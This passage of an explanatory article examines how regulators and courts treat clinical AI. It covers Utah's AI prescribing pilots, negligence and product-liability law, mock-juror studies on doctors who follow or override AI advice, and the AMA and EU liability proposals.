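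In Utah, each AI renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but in the agreement the state's licensing division promises not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber, provided they don't deal directly with the patient. Once the pilot became autonomous, a physician could therefore be named on a prescription without having considered it and face no professional discipline for relying on the AI. The office's FAQ nevertheless says that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". The company must still have insurance or insure itself, and patients keep their usual legal remedies.

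It's also unclear whether a state can permit this without the FDA. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### A first prescription for acne

Utah now lets AI issue some initial prescriptions as well as renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved a Nolla Health service that prescribes for acne. The system diagnoses mild or moderate acne and chooses among low-risk creams and gels. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

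At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to switch to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI never misses a condition that should have made it stop. A severe adverse event would bring back full review. Patients can speak to a physician for free at any time.

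### The World Health Organization and China

The World Health Organization put protecting human autonomy first among six principles in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021). The guidance says people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions, which seems to rule out much autonomous AI. It also recommends that clinicians and patients help evaluate a system and that people supervise it at critical points in its development and use, which could allow the system to handle routine cases alone. The guidance isn't binding, so each country can decide how strictly to read it.

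China's 2022 regulations on internet diagnosis and treatment are much clearer. They bar AI from taking the place of a doctor or generating prescriptions automatically, and they require the treating doctor to write each prescription personally. Utah's second phase would be illegal under those rules even if the system never made a mistake.

### What the permitted uses have in common

The eye test and the Utah pilots all involve a narrow task and a short list of possible actions. They exclude patients likely to be complicated and send doubtful cases to a person. Someone else, such as the eye specialist who sees a referred patient or the pharmacist who fills a prescription, usually has a chance to catch a mistake. A company must accept responsibility or arrange insurance before it treats anyone.

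Utah's FAQ says the state is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This sensible principle would rule out testing AI on Dr Parker's decision, because either a clot or a bleed could kill her patient.

None of these rules gives an AI system final clinical authority on the grounds that it is more accurate than doctors. The FDA often compares a new device with an older one, but it judged the eye test against fixed targets. Utah comes closer, since the Doctronic agreement requires "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, but it measures this mainly by how often physicians agree with the AI.

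Agreement is a poor test for a system that might be better than the physicians checking it. Suppose an AI gets 99 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and physicians get 90 right. They can agree on at most 91, the 90 that both get right and one that both get wrong. The AI would fail Nolla's 95% requirement because of the physicians' mistakes, and a system that copied all those mistakes would pass.

A fairer test would have independent experts judge the disagreements, or follow patients to see who was right. Doctronic's application cites a somewhat similar test of 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time, and expert reviewers preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of the cases where the two differed. The study came from Doctronic itself, so an outside group should repeat it.

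Regulators would also need to know how often doctors misdiagnose patients. Emanuel told Southwick that comparing AI with doctors requires those data, and that nobody has a good estimate. He also conceded that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine, so a regulator might demand that an AI system be far safer than a doctor before letting it decide alone.

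## Who is liable when the clinician and the AI disagree

In most care that involves AI, a clinician still makes the decision, so a patient harmed by that decision would most obviously sue the clinician. The hospital and the developer may be liable too, though claims against developers are often harder to win. Neither following the AI nor overriding it is a complete defence. Liability usually depends on whether a competent clinician could have made the same decision, and courts have barely begun to decide how AI advice affects that test.

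### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their injury. A doctor's duty to a patient is rarely disputed. Courts judge the breach against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, so a doctor can make a wrong decision without being negligent.

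In English law, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did, even if other doctors would have acted differently (*Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, 1957). In *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. In the United States, a jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint.

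In Dr Parker's case, responsible doctors could support either monitoring or full-dose anticoagulants. Under *Bolam*, she could probably defend either choice, whatever PE-TER recommended. Her greater legal risk may be failing to tell the patient about the option she didn't prefer.

Claims can also fail on causation. Even if a court found that monitoring was negligent, a patient who had a second clot would still have to show that the full dose would probably have prevented it. If 5 in 100 similar patients have another clot with monitoring and 2 do with the full dose, the drug prevents 3 of the 5, or 60%, which might be enough. If 3 do with the full dose, the drug prevents only 40%, and the claim would probably fail. Judges are wary of relying on such figures alone, because they describe a group and not the individual patient.

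### Follow or override, right or wrong

Much of the later legal work starts from Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right and whether the doctor followed it, which makes eight scenarios. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, summarises their conclusion that a doctor faced liability only for departing from the standard of care and injuring the patient. Applying that rule to the four scenarios that end in injury gives this result:

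| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Overrides it | Yes |
| Standard care, but wrong | Follows it | No |
| Nonstandard care, and right | Overrides it | No |
| Nonstandard care, but wrong | Follows it | Yes |

Under this rule, a doctor who rejects better advice is safe from liability as long as the treatment they give instead is standard. Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" way to use AI was to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. But if doctors used it only that way, patients would lose the benefit of AI whenever it could improve on standard care.

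The position of the hospital and the developer also depends on who was right.

If the clinician follows the system and it is right, the patient normally has no injury to sue over. But a good decision can still turn out badly, for example when a well-chosen anticoagulant causes a bleed. The patient could then sue for lack of informed consent if nobody mentioned that risk. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, the Oxford legal scholar Amelie Berz argues that an English doctor may also have to warn patients when a system is known to work less well for people like them.

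If the clinician follows the system and it is wrong, the patient may be able to sue the clinician, the hospital and the developer. The claim against the clinician would be that a competent colleague would have questioned the advice. The hospital could be liable as the clinician's employer, or for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining the system. The developer could be liable for a defective product or for failing to warn of its limits. *Medical AI and tort liability* (Cohen, Slottje and Gerke, 2024) also discusses pre-emption, the principle in US law that federal law can block claims under state law. It protects the makers of many devices that have been through the FDA's most demanding review. A developer can also argue that it had to warn only the doctor, not the patient.

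If the clinician overrides a system that was right, the developer bears little liability unless the software displayed its warning badly. The patient would sue the clinician and the hospital that employs them, and the AI's output could be the patient's best evidence. According to the 2026 article *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images. Jurors who have seen the abnormality marked on a scan may find it hard to believe that a careful radiologist could miss it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* calls this hindsight bias a major influence on whether people think a radiologist should have spotted something.

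If the clinician overrides a system that was wrong, there is usually no injury and no claim. But a court would judge the clinician on the treatment they gave, not the one they rejected. If Dr Parker rightly rejected the full dose but gave a clot-dissolving drug that caused a serious bleed, PE-TER's mistake would be no defence.

### When a doctor might have to follow the AI

Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use superior machines. Berz thinks superior accuracy isn't enough under English law, because a system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, or may not do so for a particular patient. Her argument covers systems that analyse scans or predict risks, but not generative AI such as chatbots.

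In her view, a duty to follow a system's advice could arise only under three conditions:

- A regulator has approved the system, and the doctor is using it for its intended purpose.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the National Health Service, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

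Even then, a doctor could depart from the advice for a good reason, such as the patient being unlike those the system was designed for. General unease about AI wouldn't be enough. If doctors came to use the system routinely, professional custom could eventually take the place of NICE's endorsement.

The requirement to understand the recommendation is the most debatable. Explanations often don't help doctors detect an AI's errors, so they seem a poor basis for deciding when to follow it. Suppose NICE found that a system halved the number of missed brain bleeds but couldn't explain its alerts. A doctor who ignored an alert without ordering another scan might struggle to defend that decision, even if they hadn't understood the alert. Berz notes that English courts have found it indefensible not to use available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm. She also accepts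 that when the consequences could be grave, the lack of a clear reason for a prediction may oblige a doctor to investigate further.

Following endorsed advice would usually count as reasonable practice, but a doctor could still be negligent for using a system on types of patients it wasn't tested on, or for ignoring laboratory results that contradicted its advice.

Good records can protect doctors whichever choice they make. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels at work, so the Court of Appeal viewed the employee's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks judges could treat a hospital similarly if it failed to keep an AI system's outputs. Dr Parker should therefore record PE-TER's advice and why she disagreed. A note that the comparison group seemed to exclude people with a history of bleeding would be much more useful in court than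 the words "clinical judgement".

### What the courts have said

No court appears to have ruled on whether a clinician was negligent for following or overriding an AI system they disagreed with. Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on medical AI in 2019. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, September 2026) still describes real cases as too few to study.

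The closest ruling on this question is a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision about a death after screening for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, the software's developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The court ruled on the developer's responsibility, not on what doctors should do when they disagree with the software. But the decision suggests that leaving final authority with doctors can protect the company that sells the AI. Patients usually haven't seen or consented to the licensing agreement.

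Other courts may be less lenient with developers. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim and Owens that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

More medical rulings will probably come, since lawyers have been suing sooner over new technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over a new kind of scan took more than ten years to follow for ultrasound, eight for CT and four for MRI. But most malpractice claims settle out of court, so lawyers could negotiate over AI disagreements for years before a judge rules on one.

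### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

There are no rulings on this question, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

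The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story:

- The radiologist didn't use AI.
- The AI missed the abnormality too.
- The AI missed it too, and participants learned the AI's error rate.
- The AI found the abnormality.
- The AI found it, and participants learned the AI's error rate.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, compared with about 56% when the radiologist didn't use AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed.

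When the AI also missed the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient. The radiologist fared only slightly better than with no AI, and with about 130 people reading each version, the difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement with the AI therefore gave the radiologist little clear protection by itself.

Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist much more. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. This makes sense if only, say, one all-clear in 100 is wrong, because a bleed that the AI missed was then probably hard to see. When the AI has raised an alarm, the more useful figure is how many of its alarms are false. If half are, a radiologist has good reason to doubt any one of them. Bernstein thinks people who aren't told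 these error rates tend to assume that AI is "magic".

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published by the same group in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In its scenario, AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

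The second reading didn't help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants seem to have credited the radiologist for an independent look, although the experiment can't separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of reading first without AI. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice would have to weigh the lower liability against the extra time. The order that looks best to a jury may not be best for patients, since clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did better when they saw the AI's analysis first.

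### How mock jurors judge a choice of treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment based on the scenarios of Price and colleagues. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and her doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

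Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians. Higher average ratings mean that participants found the doctor's decision more reasonable:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
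| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.1 as 60.07, but its other statistics show that this is a misprint.)

All four groups thought rejecting the AI's advice was less reasonable than accepting it when the AI recommended the standard dose. They gave accepting and rejecting fairly similar ratings when it recommended the nonstandard dose.

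In the two versions where the patient received the standard dose, the harm was the same and only the AI's advice differed. In 2020, the American public rated the doctor 5.8 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.6 if the AI had recommended a different dose and the doctor had rejected its advice. Under Price and colleagues' rule, giving the standard dose should have protected the doctor equally in both cases. The gap was smaller in 2023, at about 0.4 points, and among German physicians it could have been due to chance.

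Price and colleagues, quoted by HealthExec, predicted that relying on AI would become a defence well before rejecting AI became a ground for liability. Jurors may not follow that order, because in all these experiments at least some of them already held the rejection of AI advice against the doctor.

### What mock juries can't show

The participants in these experiments read a short scenario and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear from experts on both sides, listen to lawyers and deliberate together before reaching a verdict. A good defence expert could explain why a radiologist might reasonably dismiss an AI's warning, which might reduce or remove the penalty, while an expert for the patient could increase it.

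The experiments also don't measure how often patients are harmed or how many of those patients sue. If following the AI halved the number of injuries but made a doctor slightly more likely to lose each resulting case, the doctor would still face less legal risk by following it. Tobia and colleagues make a similar point, and add that a doctor who is very confident the AI's advice would hurt the patient should not follow it just for legal protection.

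The treatment experiments asked participants to rate reasonableness, not to reach a verdict. Most of the average ratings were above the middle of the scale, so many participants might not have found the doctor liable at all. The radiology experiments asked for something like a verdict, but only about the radiologist, so they can't show how jurors would divide responsibility if the hospital and the developer were also in court.

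### Blame for whoever is nearest

That radiologist may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. They made serious mistakes, but an account that mentions only those mistakes leaves out how the system made them more likely.

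A doctor who approves AI recommendations all day and misses a bad one could be in much the same position. Who should answer for a decision morally is a separate question, but the law can make the problem worse if it treats a doctor's signature as proof that the doctor controlled the decision. Price writes that giving physicians the final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice".

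In *Calibrating AI Reliance* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers call the resulting pressure on physicians a "superhuman dilemma". Physicians must rely on AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, often without any way to tell which it is. When a patient is injured, people may blame the physician for trusting the AI too much or too little. Patil and colleagues want health organisations to share this burden, for instance by providing checklists and training on simulated cases.

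However, the clinician nearest to the harm can still be to blame. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning without looking at the scan properly has been careless, whoever designed the software. Elish's idea applies best when the clinician had no realistic chance of catching the error.

For now, much of the legal burden falls on physicians and hospitals, according to the law professor Sara Gerke in Medical Economics (2025). Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 surgeons in the United States and the European Union, who generally accepted that ultimate responsibility was theirs even when they used AI. Radiologists were more divided in a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, where 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

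### The American Medical Association's proposals

In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the framework's main argument, that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how it is built and used. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, under which a customer may agree to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues. A hospital that agreed to such a clause could end up paying even if a court found the developer responsible.

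In November, the association went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. It says that anyone who requires physicians to use a particular product, such as a hospital or an insurer, should be responsible for any harmful errors it causes.

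The last proposal is the easiest to defend, because whoever makes a tool compulsory prevents physicians from avoiding it. Disclosure is also sensible, because it would give doctors the error rates they need to judge a system's advice and, if Bernstein's results hold in real trials, to defend themselves afterwards.

It is more doubtful whether doctors who follow the AI's advice should be shielded from liability. Developers are likely to object that the doctor examined the patient, chose to rely on the advice and may have had information the software lacked. They could also argue that a doctor with no liability has less reason to check the advice. Small companies might not be able to afford the insurance, although perhaps a company that can't pay for the harm its product causes shouldn't be selling it to hospitals.

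Much would depend on what "as intended" means. Many American products' exemption from device regulation depends on independent review by the doctor, and a developer could say that the intended use includes this review. A doctor who accepted bad advice without checking its sources would then lose the shield when they most needed it. If "as intended" didn't include checking, the shield would protect a doctor who approved everything, and their final authority would have no clear purpose.

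An injured patient might also have nobody left to sue if a law protected the doctor while a licensing agreement or federal pre-emption protected the developer. The law should therefore protect doctors only where the patient has a workable claim against someone else or access to a compensation fund that pays without proof of fault. Berz suggests considering such funds for limited areas where nobody can realistically establish who caused the harm.

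### Product liability in Europe

The European Union will soon make it easier to bring claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

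That would still be difficult for a patient who can't see inside the system, so courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence. In some cases, they will also be able to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

The directive also limits the defence that succeeded in Alabama. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. It also can't pay the patient less because someone else, such as a doctor who failed to catch the error, contributed to the harm. The company may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards.

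Developers won't have to pay for every wrong answer. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a diagnostic system never to miss anything. If a developer correctly states that its software misses one clot in 200, a court might decide that a given miss wasn't a defect. The patient would then have to claim against the doctor or the hospital under national negligence law. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it.

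PE-TER has been in use for more than five years, so claims about it would generally fall under the older product liability rules, unless an update had changed it enough to count as a new product.

### Deference or more tests

Liability now seems to give radiologists a reason to take the AI's warnings seriously, which often means ordering more tests. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety, discomfort and extra scans.

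Fear of liability can push radiologists toward defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI flagged could be sued, while one who orders an unnecessary scan faces almost no consequences. When the radiologist suspects a problem that the AI didn't flag, the AI's negative result offers little legal protection, so the safest course is still to investigate.

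Investigating every bleed suspected by either the radiologist or the AI could mean many more tests. Suppose that among 990 people without a brain bleed, the radiologist would flag 30 and the AI 60, with 10 flagged by both. Following up every flag would mean 80 unnecessary investigations, compared with 30 for the radiologist's alone. Some extra scans are worth doing if they catch enough bleeds, but fear of a lawsuit is a poor way to decide how many to do.

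The incentives for treatment are different because another test often can't settle the question. When the AI recommends standard care, doctors have a strong legal reason to follow it, and Tacconelli and colleagues think they should reject it only if they firmly believe something else would be much better. When the AI recommends nonstandard care, older legal analysis favours rejecting it, while the mock jurors were roughly neutral. Liability therefore encourages doctors to defer to the AI mainly when it recommends what most of them would have done anyway.

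These are inferences from legal rules and the reactions of mock jurors. They don't show how doctors behave, and many doctors may not know enough about the law to respond to it so precisely. Fear of being sued could matter more than the actual risk. In a survey of breast imaging specialists cited by *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named a lawsuit as a source of stress.

Dr Parker has more freedom than most clinicians because responsible doctors could support either of her options. That could change if her hospital made PE-TER's recommendation its standard protocol. She could still choose monitoring but would need to be ready to explain why the protocol didn't suit a patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding.
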